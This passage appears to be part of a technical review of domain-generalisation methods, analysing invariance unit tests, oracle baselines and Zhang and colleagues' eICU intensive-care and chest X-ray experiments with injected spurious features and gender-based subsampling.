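The model classifies the mismatched examples correctly only if $A > B$. For a given $A$, the value of $B$ that minimises this loss stays above $A$ until $A$ reaches about 2.08. The five animal features add up to only 0.05, so each needs a weight of about 42 for $A$ to reach that value. The background features need weights of only 0.42 to contribute the same amount.

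In the oracle's pooled training data, the background matches the animal about 55% of the time, because environments with more cows also have more grass. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.18 for $A$, which requires weights of about 4. Removing most of the competing cue reduces the required weights by a factor of eleven.

The training loss approaches zero only if $A - B$ grows without limit, so an ERM model trained for long enough would end up classifying by the animal. ERM's gap on Example 2 therefore seems to result from stopping training too early. Koyama and Yamaguchi reran the published code with 50,000 updates instead of 10,000. With five environments, ERM had an error of 0.00 on Example 2 and 0.03 on the rotated version. They also changed the number of environments, so longer training may not explain all of the improvement. IRM's error was still 0.46 on both versions.

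*Enhancing Unit-Tests for Invariance Discovery* (De Bartolomeis, Orvieto and Parascandolo, 2022) reports that established algorithms can solve one of the problems with better hyperparameters alone. Aubin and colleagues' tuning procedure also favours the oracle. They try 20 random settings per method and keep the one with the lowest validation error. The oracle's validation data are shuffled like the test data, but the other methods' validation data still contain the spurious correlation, so on Example 3, as on Colored MNIST, this procedure would reject a perfect invariant predictor.

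In Example 3, three environments do not contain enough information to identify the invariant features. A weighted sum of the spurious features can have a mean of exactly +1 for one label and −1 for the other in all three environments, since this imposes only three linear equations on five weights. The noise is the same in every environment, so this sum has the same relation to the label in all three and is indistinguishable from an invariant feature in the training data. With six environments, there are six equations for five weights and generally no solution. Aubin and colleagues found that IRMv1 and ANDMask approached the oracle at about six environments.

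ANDMask can work with fewer environments when the features are not rotated. In Koyama and Yamaguchi's runs with five environments, its error was 0.01 on Example 3 and 0.50 on the rotated version, probably because it compares gradient directions weight by weight. A given spurious feature points the same way in all five environments with probability 1/16, whereas an invariant feature always does. Rotation mixes the two kinds of feature in every input, which removes this difference.

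### Recovering the invariant features before fitting

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, separate the two difficulties by finding the invariant features first and then fitting an ordinary ERM classifier to them. One of their algorithms, ISR-Mean, works as follows:

1. Average the inputs of all examples with the positive label, separately in each environment.
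2. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these averages differ between environments.
3. Keep the directions with the least variation, as many as there are invariant features.
4. Project the training data onto those directions and train a linear classifier by ERM.

The method works because, for a given label, the invariant features have the same averages in every environment. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their data model and with unlimited data, ISR-Mean finds the optimal invariant predictor if there are more environments than spurious features. Their second algorithm, ISR-Cov, compares covariances instead of averages and needs only two environments, provided the variance of the spurious features differs between them.

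Wang and colleagues tested the algorithms on the four classification problems, with two to ten environments. On Examples 2 and 2s, both algorithms matched the oracle with a few environments. On Examples 3 and 3s, both needed more than five, in line with the theorem for ISR-Mean. Those two problems violate ISR-Cov's assumption because the variances are equal, so the researchers made versions with unequal variances. On these, ISR-Cov matched the oracle with only two environments.

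In Example 2, the animal features are still tiny after the projection, although Wang and colleagues scaled them by 0.02 rather than 0.01. The classifier nevertheless matched the oracle's performance, which suggests that small features are a serious obstacle mainly when a larger competing cue is present. For cows, the average of every background feature is about 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98 in the three default environments, so the averages differ along a single direction and two environments are enough to reveal it.

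### How the gap depends on the strength of the attribute

Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, object that the tests do not vary the scale of the true weights. Aubin and colleagues draw the weights in Example 1 at random, but always from a standard normal distribution. Xiao and Madhyastha tested four variants of a similar regression problem, with and without a hidden confounder and with two noise models. IRMv1 outperformed ERM in all four when they drew the weights from a normal distribution with a scale of 0.35, but did worse than ERM in all four when the scale was 0.1.

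They suggest that IRMv1 does worse when the best weights are far from 1, the value at which it fixes its multiplier, but they do not identify the cause. A weaker attribute may be part of the explanation. Suppose the effect in the one-cause example is $X_2 \leftarrow cY + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$, with $\sigma^2 = 1$. If ERM trains on unshuffled data from this environment, its risk on shuffled data exceeds the attribute-blind rule's by 1.00 when $c = 1$ and by only 0.01 when $c = 0.1$. In the second case, ERM is already close to the oracle, so an invariance penalty can reduce the risk only slightly. A ranking of methods by their oracle gap on Example 1 therefore holds only for the scale of weights used there.

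*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) measures reliance on spurious features directly, using a regression close to Example 1 with five invariant and five spurious features. It reports how far the invariant weights are from their true value of 1 and how far the spurious weights are from 0. An oracle gap combines both errors in one number. In the one-cause example with $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, the ERM model's gap on shuffled data is 2.197, of which 0.439 comes from giving $X_1$ too little weight and 1.758 from giving $X_2$ any weight.

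*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* scores methods in its synthetic test by the fraction of the true invariant features they select, not by prediction error. The default problem has 20 features, of which four are invariant, and some of the spurious ones appear partly invariant across the four environments. The experiment compares faster methods with an exhaustive search, which at this size checks all 4,845 possible sets of four features. A perfect score is possible by construction, so the test doesn't need an oracle model as an upper bound.

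## Intensive-care deaths: an oracle trained on the test region

The shuffled oracle is a ceiling because no model can gain anything from the spurious features in its test data. A model trained on the test region's hospitals, however, can learn any feature that predicts the outcome there, including spurious ones. Zhang and colleagues used such a model as a reference when they compared eight training methods on intensive-care records from the United States. They ran the comparison on the original records and again after adding misleading features of known strength, so one can calculate how much those features contribute to the oracle's score.

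The records come from eICU, a database of over 200,000 admissions to more than 200 American hospitals. The task is to predict, from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay, whether the patient will die in hospital. Zhang and colleagues kept only each patient's first intensive-care stay, and excluded patients who died within the 48 hours or were younger than 18 or older than 89. This left 30,680 patients, of whom 11.48% died. A recurrent neural network received hourly measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure, and fixed facts such as age, gender and admission weight.

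The environments are regions of the country.

| Region | Role | Patients | Hospitals | Died (%) | African American (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest | Training | 10,985 | 69 | 9.43 | 8.33 |
| West | Training | 4,527 | 41 | 14.42 | 2.64 |
| Northeast | Training | 2,495 | 13 | 13.19 | 2.40 |
| Missing (no region recorded) | Validation | 1,846 | 25 | 12.68 | 5.99 |
| South | Test | 10,827 | 52 | 11.74 | 20.80 |

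Zhang and colleagues chose South as the test region because its demographics looked the most distinct. They list the training regions as Midwest, South and West in the text, but with Northeast instead of South in the tables. The tables are presumably right, since the test region must be unseen during training.

The eight methods include ERM. Group DRO here minimises the loss in the worst training region, and IRM and IGA are the invariance methods from the earlier experiments. VREx penalises the variance of the loss across regions, and RVP penalises its standard deviation. CORAL aligns the means and covariances of the network's internal representations across regions, and MLDG is a meta-learning method. For each method, Zhang and colleagues tried ten random settings, kept the model with the best validation AUROC, and repeated the procedure five times. They did all of this once with validation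 patients from the training regions and once with validation patients from Missing.

### OracleID and OracleMerged

OracleID, the test-trained oracle, learns only from the training split of South. "ID" presumably stands for "in-distribution". It does not mean that the model receives a patient's group identity. OracleMerged, the pooled oracle, learns from the training splits of all environments.

Zhang and colleagues describe the oracles' performance as an "informal upper bound" on the performance of any of the eight algorithms. They also use the difference in performance between the oracles and ERM as a rough measure of how distinct the test environment is. Some of their results are hard to reconcile with either use.

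### Unmodified records: the oracle scores below ERM

On the original eICU data, OracleID had an AUROC of 0.852 in South, while ERM had 0.879 without training on any patients from South. All eight methods beat OracleID when Zhang and colleagues selected models using patients from the training regions. When they used patients from Missing instead, seven did, and IRM fell short by 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues describe ERM as on a par with the oracles, but OracleID probably does perform worse than ERM. The difference is 0.027, and the standard deviations over the five repetitions are 0.015 and 0.009. The difference would be about 3.5 standard errors if the repetitions were independent, but they aren't quite, because they reuse the same patients.

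It also has a simple explanation, which is that ERM had about two thirds more data than the test-trained oracle, and such an oracle is guaranteed to be best only with unlimited data. The three training regions have 18,007 patients and about 2,020 deaths, while South has 10,827 patients and about 1,270 deaths. (These are totals before Zhang and colleagues set aside validation and test patients.) OracleMerged, which also trained on the patients from South, scored 0.878. Adding them to the other regions' data made no difference, which suggests that the measurements predict death in much the same way in South as elsewhere.

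Zhang and colleagues conclude that South is probably not out of distribution, and that it would be unfair to judge the methods by these results. They also varied the weight of the penalty in the methods that have one. The best scores in South came from weights so small that the method was equivalent to ERM. Enforcing invariance more strongly could reduce the AUROC significantly, since the penalty can only restrict what the model learns when there is no harmful attribute to remove.

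The oracle gap on these data, −0.027, combines any real difference between South and the other regions with the effect of having less training data. It cannot be a distance between regions because it is negative.

Later work on eICU casts doubt on using demographics to choose a test region. *On Expert Estimation in Hierarchical Mixture of Experts* (2024) instead compares models trained on a region's own data with models trained on the other regions, and takes the region with the largest gap as the target, which was Midwest rather than South. *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Critical Care* (2022) proposes a model-based search for out-of-distribution environments within eICU. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) report that researchers in follow-up work on eICU also struggled to find domains to which models fail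 to generalise. They suggest that with so many hospitals in the database, almost every test hospital resembles at least one training hospital.

Their own study covered four intensive-care databases from the United States, Switzerland and the Netherlands, including eICU. Differences between databases were much larger. A model that predicted acute kidney injury lost up to 0.21 in AUROC when they moved it from the Dutch database to eICU.

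Even within eICU, some ways of dividing the data produce large gaps. *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) tests readmission prediction under shifts between institutions and reports an AUROC of 51.3% for the baseline, 62.1% for the best method and 69.3% for an "Oracle". The table has no attribute-blind reference, so it does not show how far a method that relied only on stable relationships could close the 7.2-point gap between the best method and the Oracle.

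### Two misleading features

Since South behaved like the other regions, Zhang and colleagues created shifts themselves. One of these, CorrLabel, adds a binary feature to each patient's record by copying the outcome and flipping it with a probability that depends on the region. This probability is $\beta - 0.1$, $\beta$ and $\beta + 0.1$ in the three training regions, 0.5 in Missing, where the feature is pure noise, and 0.9 in South, where it is usually wrong. With $\beta = 0.1$, the feature is identical to the outcome in one of the training regions.

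The added feature plays the same role as colour in Colored MNIST, but the data come from real patients. Zhang and colleagues include an attribute-blind reference, an ERM model trained without the added feature. This is the same model as in the unmodified experiment, so its AUROC in South is 0.879 with selection on the training regions and 0.871 with selection on Missing.

The table gives the CorrLabel results in South, with models selected on the training regions.

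| $\beta$ | Flip probabilities in training | OracleID | OracleMerged | ERM | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.963 | 0.767 | 0.305 | 0.400 (IGA) |
| 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.963 | 0.862 | 0.694 | 0.726 (IGA) |
| 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.963 | 0.911 | 0.865 | 0.872 (CORAL) |

With $\beta = 0.1$, IGA improved on ERM by 0.095 but still ranked patients worse than chance. The choice of validation data mattered much more than the choice of method. When Zhang and colleagues selected models on Missing, ERM rose from 0.305 to 0.678, and the best method, IRM, scored 0.733. The added feature is random in Missing, so a model that relies on it scores poorly in validation there. Selecting on the training regions favours models that rely on the feature, as on Colored MNIST.

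CorrNoise changes an existing feature instead of adding one. It adds Gaussian noise to each patient's admission weight, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean of $\lambda$ for patients who die and $-\lambda$ for patients who survive. This imitates sicker patients having more extreme values of some measurement in certain regions. The training regions have $\lambda$ equal to $\beta - \delta$, $\beta$ and $\beta + \delta$. $\lambda$ is 0 in Missing and −1 in South, so the relationship is reversed in South.

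| $\beta$ | $\delta$ | OracleID | OracleMerged | ERM | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.959 | 0.794 | 0.388 | 0.440 (CORAL) |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.959 | 0.826 | 0.556 | 0.655 (RVP) |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.959 | 0.717 | 0.209 | 0.234 (CORAL) |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.959 | 0.730 | 0.244 | 0.281 (MLDG) |

The values of $\delta$ in this table are the ones Zhang and colleagues print beside their results. Their description of the experiment gives 0.1 and 0.5 instead, so anyone repeating it would have to check the code. The direction of the effect is the same whichever pair is right. When the difference between the training regions is larger, the noise predicts the outcome less consistently, and most of the models score higher.

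The attribute-blind reference slightly overstates how well a model can do on CorrNoise by ignoring the corrupted feature. The reference is trained on unmodified records, so it can use a patient's true weight, which a model that ignores the corrupted feature doesn't have.

### Splitting the gap

If $B$ is the ERM model trained without the added feature, the earlier decomposition splits each gap in the CorrLabel experiment into a shortfall and a local value. All models in the table were selected on the training regions, so $S(B) = 0.879$.

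| Setting | Method | Gap to OracleID | Shortfall | Local value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.1$ | ERM | 0.658 | 0.574 | 0.084 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | IGA | 0.563 | 0.479 | 0.084 |
| $\beta = 0.3$ | ERM | 0.269 | 0.185 | 0.084 |
| $\beta = 0.3$ | IGA | 0.237 | 0.153 | 0.084 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | ERM | 0.098 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | CORAL | 0.091 | 0.007 | 0.084 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, most of the gap arises because the methods fail to ignore the attribute. Comparing them with either OracleID or the attribute-blind model would lead to the same conclusion, because both models score far above every method.

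With $\beta = 0.5$, they lead to opposite conclusions. ERM is 0.098 below OracleID, which suggests substantial room for improvement, but 86% of that gap is local value. The attribute is uninformative on average across the training regions, so ERM gains almost nothing in training by using it and scores only 0.014 below the attribute-blind model. No method that ignores the attribute could improve on ERM by much more than that.

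The local value of 0.084 combines two opposing effects. Adding the feature raised OracleID's score in South from 0.852 to 0.963, a gain of 0.111, but OracleID loses 0.027 by training on South alone. Reporting only the 0.084 would understate how much the oracle gains from the attribute.

When models are selected on Missing, IRM's gap at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.230, the sum of a shortfall of 0.138 and a local value of 0.092. Zhang and colleagues therefore have good reason to say that the methods, even in their best case, remain poor compared with a model that ignores the correlation.

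### How far the oracle depends on the attribute

Zhang and colleagues write that OracleID is "completely reliant" on the spurious correlation in the test environment, and they therefore predict that it would transfer very poorly. They report no score for OracleID outside South.

The claim that OracleID relies completely on the attribute is too strong. For a random pair of South patients, one who died and one who survived, the reversed attribute ranks them correctly with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$, wrongly with probability $0.1^2 = 0.01$, and equally with probability 0.18. With ties counted as half, the attribute alone has an AUROC of 0.90. OracleID scored 0.963, so it must also use the clinical measurements.

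To estimate how such a model would perform elsewhere, suppose the clinical measurements produce a risk score with an AUROC of 0.87, normally distributed with equal variance among patients who die and patients who survive. In CorrLabel, the attribute is by construction independent of this score given the outcome. The ideal model for South then adds $\ln 9$ to a patient's log-odds of death when the reversed attribute indicates death, and subtracts $\ln 9$ when it indicates survival.

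Let $a = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$, let $\Phi$ be the standard normal distribution function, and let $z \approx 1.13$ be the value for which $\Phi(z) = 0.87$. In an environment with flip probability $p$, the model's AUROC is

$$p^2\,\Phi\!\left(z+\frac{a}{z}\right) + 2p(1-p)\,\Phi(z) + (1-p)^2\,\Phi\!\left(z-\frac{a}{z}\right).$$

The terms correspond to pairs that the reversed attribute ranks correctly, pairs with the same value of the attribute, and pairs that it ranks wrongly.

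| Reversed attribute's ranking of a pair | Share of pairs, $p = 0.9$ | Share of pairs, $p = 0.5$ | Share of pairs, $p = 0.1$ | Chance that the model ranks the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81% | 25% | 1% | 99.9% |
| Tied | 18% | 50% | 18% | 87% |
| Wrong | 1% | 25% | 81% | 20% |
| **Calculated AUROC** | **0.97** | **0.74** | **0.33** | |

The calculated score in South is close to the reported 0.963. With a random attribute, the model would still rank patients much better than chance, but its score would be 0.13 below that of a model without the attribute. It would do worse than chance with a flip probability of 0.1, which is close to conditions in the training regions. When the attribute ranks a pair of patients in the wrong order, the clinical evidence has to outweigh odds of 81 to 1, and it does so only a fifth of the time.

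Zhang and colleagues' ERM result provides a check on the calculation, because they trained ERM at an average flip probability of 0.1 and tested it at 0.9, the same transfer in the opposite direction. By symmetry, the calculation again gives 0.33, and the reported score is 0.305. A model that used only the attribute would have scored 0.10, so ERM did not rely on it completely either, although Zhang and colleagues describe it in the same terms.

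The exact figures depend on the clinical score's AUROC. If it is 0.852, the value OracleID achieved without the added feature, the calculation gives 0.964 in South, 0.71 with a random attribute and 0.28 at a flip probability of 0.1. If it is 0.879, the calculation gives 0.97, 0.75 and 0.36, respectively.

The formula also shows how much the attribute could change before using it became a disadvantage. With a clinical AUROC of 0.87, the model trained on South outperforms a model without the attribute when the flip probability is above about 0.69, and does worse than chance when it is below about 0.25. "Very poorly" is a fair description of transfer to a region where the correlation is reversed, but smaller changes would cause a moderate loss or none.

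A similar calculation works for CorrNoise. If Zhang and colleagues added the noise after scaling admission weight to unit variance, and if uncorrupted weight does not predict the outcome, the corrupted feature alone would have an AUROC of 0.90 in South. Combining it with the clinical score would give 0.955, compared with the reported 0.959. The same model would score about 0.77 where $\lambda = 0$ and 0.42 where $\lambda = 1$. In the opposite direction, the ERM model trained with an average $\lambda$ of 1 and the smaller $\delta$ scored 0.388.

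### Why OracleMerged can fall below a model without the attribute

With $\beta = 0.1$, OracleMerged scored 0.767 in South, about 0.11 below the ERM model trained without the added feature. It also scored lower than this attribute-blind model in all four CorrNoise settings. A method that ignored the attribute, as intended, would therefore exceed this supposed upper bound by a wide margin.

As on Colored MNIST, the explanation lies in the mixture of training data. If the flip probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 belong to Midwest, West and Northeast in that order, and each region counts in proportion to its number of patients, the flip probability in the pooled data is

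$$\frac{10{,}985 \times 0 + 4{,}527 \times 0.1 + 2{,}495 \times 0.2 + 10{,}827 \times 0.9}{28{,}834} \approx 0.37.$$

The attribute matches the outcome for 63% of the pooled patients, so OracleMerged learns to use it in the direction that is wrong for South, even though its training data include patients from South. The formula from the previous calculation, with the appropriate log-odds, predicts the scores of both OracleMerged and ERM in all three CorrLabel settings. The predictions for ERM weight the three training regions equally, as would happen if each training batch contained the same number of patients from each region.

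| $\beta$ | OracleMerged, calculated | OracleMerged, reported | ERM, calculated | ERM, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.767 | 0.33 | 0.305 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.862 | 0.69 | 0.694 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.911 | 0.87 | 0.865 |

The agreement is good but depends partly on those weights. Weighting the training regions by size would give 0.23, 0.62 and 0.84 for ERM, and weighting all four regions equally would give 0.69, 0.84 and 0.92 for OracleMerged. The pattern is the same in both cases.

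With $\beta = 0.3$, the pooled flip probability is 0.496. The reversed correlation in South happens to cancel the correlation elsewhere, so the attribute is almost useless in the pooled data and OracleMerged comes close to the attribute-blind model. With $\beta = 0.5$, the pooled flip probability is 0.62, and OracleMerged beats the attribute-blind model because it uses the attribute in the direction that is right for South.

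A network could in principle avoid this compromise, and approach OracleID's score, by recognising patients from South by their other features and reversing its use of the attribute for them. The match with the calculation suggests that OracleMerged did little of this, which is unsurprising because the regions are so similar.

Pooling is less risky when no single feature's relationship to the outcome reverses so sharply. On the unmodified eICU records, OracleMerged matched ERM and beat OracleID. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that models trained on all four databases, including the test database, generally performed at least as well as models trained on a single database.

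### The case for training on local patients

Zhang and colleagues treat OracleID as a practical option as well as a point of comparison. They point out that few benchmarks report such a baseline, and that a hospital could easily train a model on its own patients instead of importing one. The model would learn the hospital's spurious correlations, but they found that this approach outperformed domain generalisation in almost all cases.

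This is a reasonable defence of using the attribute. A hospital that wants predictions for its own patients has no obvious reason to give up information that is reliable there. If the local value of 0.084 persisted, predictions for those patients would be better.

However, OracleID trained on data from a whole region, and a single hospital would usually have far less. The 10,827 patients from South came from 52 hospitals, an average of about 208 patients and 24 deaths each. Even with all the region's data, the oracle performed worse than ERM on the unmodified records.

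In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) tested the single-hospital case directly, also with deaths in eICU. They kept the 46 hospitals that had at least 500 suitable stays and trained a logistic regression on half of them. They then took the largest remaining hospital, set aside 500 of its patients for testing, and trained a local model on the rest, adding 200 patients at a time. They expected the local model to start badly and eventually overtake the model transferred from the other hospitals.

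The local model's AUROC rose from 0.614 to 0.796 after 2,400 patients, but the transferred model's was 0.849. Two other hospitals showed similar patterns. Johnson and colleagues think the local model would have kept improving with more data. They used 82 features and deliberately left out treatments, which may be where hospitals differ most, so the result could understate what a local model can learn. It still shows that a test-trained oracle at one hospital can perform much worse than a model that has never trained on that hospital's patients.

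How many local patients are enough depends on how unusual the hospital is. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, studied 400,000 patients from nine databases in North America, Europe and China. They describe three regimes. With very few local patients, the external model works best unchanged. With more, it works best when refitted to the local data. With many, a model trained on local data alone works best, and the external data add nothing.

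For a Chinese children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients could match external models at predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, a day ahead. The external data came almost entirely from adults. The hospital in Johnson and colleagues' study was much more like the ones that supplied its external data, and 2,400 local patients were not enough to train a model that matched the external one.

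The middle regime is a further problem for treating OracleID as an upper bound. There, a refitted model, which keeps the structure learned from external data and adjusts its parameters to local patients, outperforms a model trained from scratch on the same patients. OracleID therefore isn't the best way to use the local data.

Londschien and colleagues also offer an alternative to the oracle gap. They convert an external model's error into the number of local patients a locally trained model would need to match it. Anchor regression penalises differences in average prediction error between environments. For several targets, matching it took about twice as many local patients as matching ordinary training, even where the reduction in error looked minor. These figures use the best penalty strength for each target. That strength was difficult to choose without data from the target, and their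 usual procedure set it too low for the most unusual hospitals, so a user could expect a smaller benefit.

An external model can also seem to transfer better than it does if there is no local model to compare it with. In one example from Rockenschaub and colleagues, a sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC, a database from a Boston hospital. A model trained on MIMIC reached 0.824 there, which showed that the eICU model had not transferred perfectly even though its AUROC had risen. They recommend reporting this kind of oracle whenever there is enough external data to train one.

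The 0.055 shortfall could still have different causes. Rockenschaub and colleagues note that a hospital's protocol may prescribe certain tests when doctors suspect sepsis, and that a model can learn to detect the tests instead of the disease. If the MIMIC model did this, part of its advantage would be local and would disappear if the protocol changed. Real records contain no labelled spurious attribute to remove, so the oracle's score alone cannot identify the cause.

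For the same reason, a hospital's own model is safe only while its practices stay roughly the same. Similarly, if a model will run only at large American hospitals and conditions there don't change, Zhang and colleagues think plain ERM could do well by relying on correlations shared across the country. If it might run anywhere in the world, they consider it critical to avoid correlations specific to the United States, even if the model then performs worse at American hospitals.

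## Gender and biased sampling: what the oracle does with a patient's group

The misleading features in the mortality experiments were artificial, so a real model could leave them out. Gender is harder to deal with because it appears in most medical records, it can be informative, and a model that relies on it may treat men and women differently. In further experiments, Zhang and colleagues made gender the spurious attribute, first in the eICU records and then in chest X-rays, by leaving some patients out without altering any patient's data.

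### Making gender predictive by leaving patients out

For each environment, Zhang and colleagues set a target rate of the outcome among men and another among women. If the actual rate in a group is too high, their algorithm randomly drops patients who have the outcome. If it is too low, the algorithm drops patients who don't. With an actual rate $\tau$ below the target $\mu$, each patient without the outcome is dropped with probability

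$$1 - \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\cdot\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}.$$

In the Midwest, 9.43% of patients died, and the target death rate for men is 80%. If men died at the region's overall rate, the algorithm keeps every man who died and drops 97% of those who survived.

| Environment | Role | Outcome | Rate among men (%) | Rate among women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest | Training | Death | 80 | 5 |
| West | Training | Death | 70 | 10 |
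| Northeast | Training | Death | 60 | 15 |
| Missing | Validation | Death | 30 | 30 |
| South | Test | Death | 10 | 50 |
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | Training | Pneumonia | 20 | 2 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | Training | Pneumonia | 10 | 3 |
| Chest-Xray8 (Bethesda) | Validation | Pneumonia | 7 | 4 |
| PadChest (Alicante, Spain) | Test | Pneumonia | 5 | 5 |

In the eICU data, being male is strong evidence of death in all three training regions but evidence of survival in South. In the X-ray data, being male is evidence of pneumonia in both training datasets but uninformative in PadChest.

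Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment twice, once with gender as an input and once without it. Even without it, the model is not attribute-blind, because a network can partly infer gender from height and weight at admission, which are still among the eICU inputs. Networks can also infer gender from images. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) reports that networks classifying Alzheimer's disease from brain scans can use sex and race as shortcuts, although people can rarely see either in the scans.

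### The oracle and ERM use gender in opposite directions

The table gives the eICU results for the South region, with models selected on the training regions. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of deaths that the model flagged, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of survivors it did not flag. Each gap is the rate for men minus the rate for women. The last column is the correlation between being male and being flagged.

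| Model | Gender | AUROC | TPR gap | TNR gap | Correlation with gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OracleID | Hidden | 0.886 | −0.179 | 0.081 | −0.314 |
| OracleID | Shown | 0.896 | −0.369 | 0.319 | −0.496 |
| OracleMerged | Hidden | 0.849 | 0.110 | −0.033 | −0.161 |
| OracleMerged | Shown | 0.826 | 0.196 | −0.064 | −0.091 |
| ERM | Hidden | 0.766 | 0.249 | −0.100 | −0.023 |
| ERM | Shown | 0.652 | 0.530 | −0.136 | 0.104 |

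Adding gender as an input to OracleID, the oracle trained on South alone, raised its AUROC by only 0.010 but doubled its TPR gap. It flagged a far larger share of the women who died than of the men who died. ERM was trained on regions where men were the ones at risk, so it did the opposite, and adding gender lowered its AUROC by 0.114.

### The missing baseline

Zhang and colleagues use the correlation with gender as a rough measure of how close a classifier is to a gender predictor, and of how robust it is to the shift. They don't report the correlation between gender and the true outcome, which is needed to interpret it. If $m$ is the share of men, $\mu_M$ and $\mu_F$ are the death rates of men and women, and $\pi$ is the overall death rate, that correlation is

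$$\rho = (\mu_M - \mu_F)\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{\pi(1-\pi)}}.$$

The subsampled South data are 82.8% male, so $\pi = 0.828 \times 0.1 + 0.172 \times 0.5 \approx 0.169$ and $\rho \approx -0.40$. A perfect predictor would therefore have a correlation of −0.40, and a correlation of zero would indicate error.

The same numbers give the AUROC of a rule that uses gender alone and ranks every woman as higher risk than every man. In South, women make up 51% of the patients who died and 10% of those who survived. With ties counted as half, the rule's AUROC is $0.5 + (0.51 - 0.10)/2 \approx 0.70$. In Midwest, women make up 10% of the patients who died and 90% of those who survived, so the rule's AUROC is about 0.10.

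(The Midwest figure depends on the 35.7% share of men that Zhang and colleagues print for the subsampled data. Applying their algorithm to the published patient counts would leave about 13% men, and the rule would then score 0.16. The same check reproduces the printed share for South.)

A more useful baseline is a model that uses the clinical measurements and ignores gender. As in the calculation for the corrupted label, suppose these measurements produce a normally distributed risk score with an AUROC of 0.87, and the score relates to death in the same way for men and women. Subsampling doesn't change this relationship, because it drops patients at random within each combination of gender and outcome. The ideal model for South adds $\ln 9$ to a woman's log-odds, since the odds of death are 1 to 1 for women and 1 to 9 for men. A model trained on the other three regions with equal weight adds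 about 3.05 to a man's log-odds.

| Predictor in South (calculated) | AUROC | TPR gap | TNR gap | Correlation with gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Gender alone | 0.70 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Clinical measurements alone | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Clinical measurements, and gender as in South | 0.91 | −0.45 | 0.32 | −0.54 |
| Clinical measurements, and gender as in training | 0.67 | 0.63 | −0.15 | 0.16 |

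The gaps are calculated with each model flagging patients above the threshold that gives it the best F1 score, which is how Zhang and colleagues chose their thresholds. F1 combines the share of deaths that a model flags with the share of flagged patients who die. The last two rows are close to the reported results for OracleID and ERM with gender shown, although the calculated TPR gaps are somewhat larger than the reported ones.

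OracleID's correlation of −0.496 is stronger than that of the true outcome, so it flags women more than their higher death rate warrants. ERM's correlation of −0.023 with gender hidden is too close to zero, since a model that ignored gender would have a correlation of about −0.20. ERM flags men disproportionately, enough to cancel the real difference in death rates.

Zero correlation between predictions and group is the wrong target because it forces errors when the groups' outcome rates differ. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any predictor that flags the same share of both groups, the error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between their outcome rates. This minimum is 40 percentage points in South and would be 75 in Midwest.

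### A small gain in AUROC and a large gap in error rates

The large TPR gap comes from the threshold. In the calculation, the ideal model for South flags anyone whose risk exceeds about 33%. Before any clinical evidence, a woman's risk is 50% and a man's is 10%, so the evidence for a man must be nine times as strong for the model to flag him. The model flags 89% of the women who die but only 45% of the men who die.

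AUROC barely reflects this because it measures ranking, and the clinical measurements already rank most pairs correctly. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, found a similar contrast without any induced bias. They tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals and found no statistically significant difference in AUROC between race groups within either hospital, but the false positive rate differed significantly in 107 models at one and 54 at the other. AUROC is therefore a poor guide to whether an oracle treats groups alike.

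Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trace such differences to calibration, meaning the agreement between predicted risks and actual rates. Ordinary training calibrates each group to its own rate of disease in the training data. They propose converting every group's predicted risks to a common rate $\pi^*$. For a group with rate $\pi_g$, this means multiplying each patient's predicted odds of disease by

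$$\frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*} \cdot \frac{1-\pi_g}{\pi_g}.$$

If $\pi^*$ is 10%, a man's risk in South stays the same and a woman's risk falls from 50% to 10%. Applying this adjustment to a well-calibrated OracleID that is shown gender would remove the $\ln 9$ and estimate the attribute-blind score that Zhang and colleagues did not report. The adjustment would require each patient's gender at test time.

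### What the gap in South measures

With 0.87 as the attribute-blind reference, the oracle gap splits as follows.

| Gender | Gap between OracleID and ERM | Shortfall | Local value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0.120 | 0.104 | 0.016 |
| Shown | 0.244 | 0.218 | 0.026 |

Nearly all of the gap is shortfall. OracleID relies on gender enough to cause a large difference in error rates, but its AUROC is only slightly above what a model could reach without gender. In the corrupted-label experiment, the attribute was worth 0.084. The reference here is assumed, and if it were 0.85, the local value with gender shown would rise to 0.046.

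Sample size also contributes to the shortfall. The algorithm implies that subsampling leaves about 9,200 of the 18,007 training patients, so ERM might have scored somewhat lower even if gender had remained uninformative.

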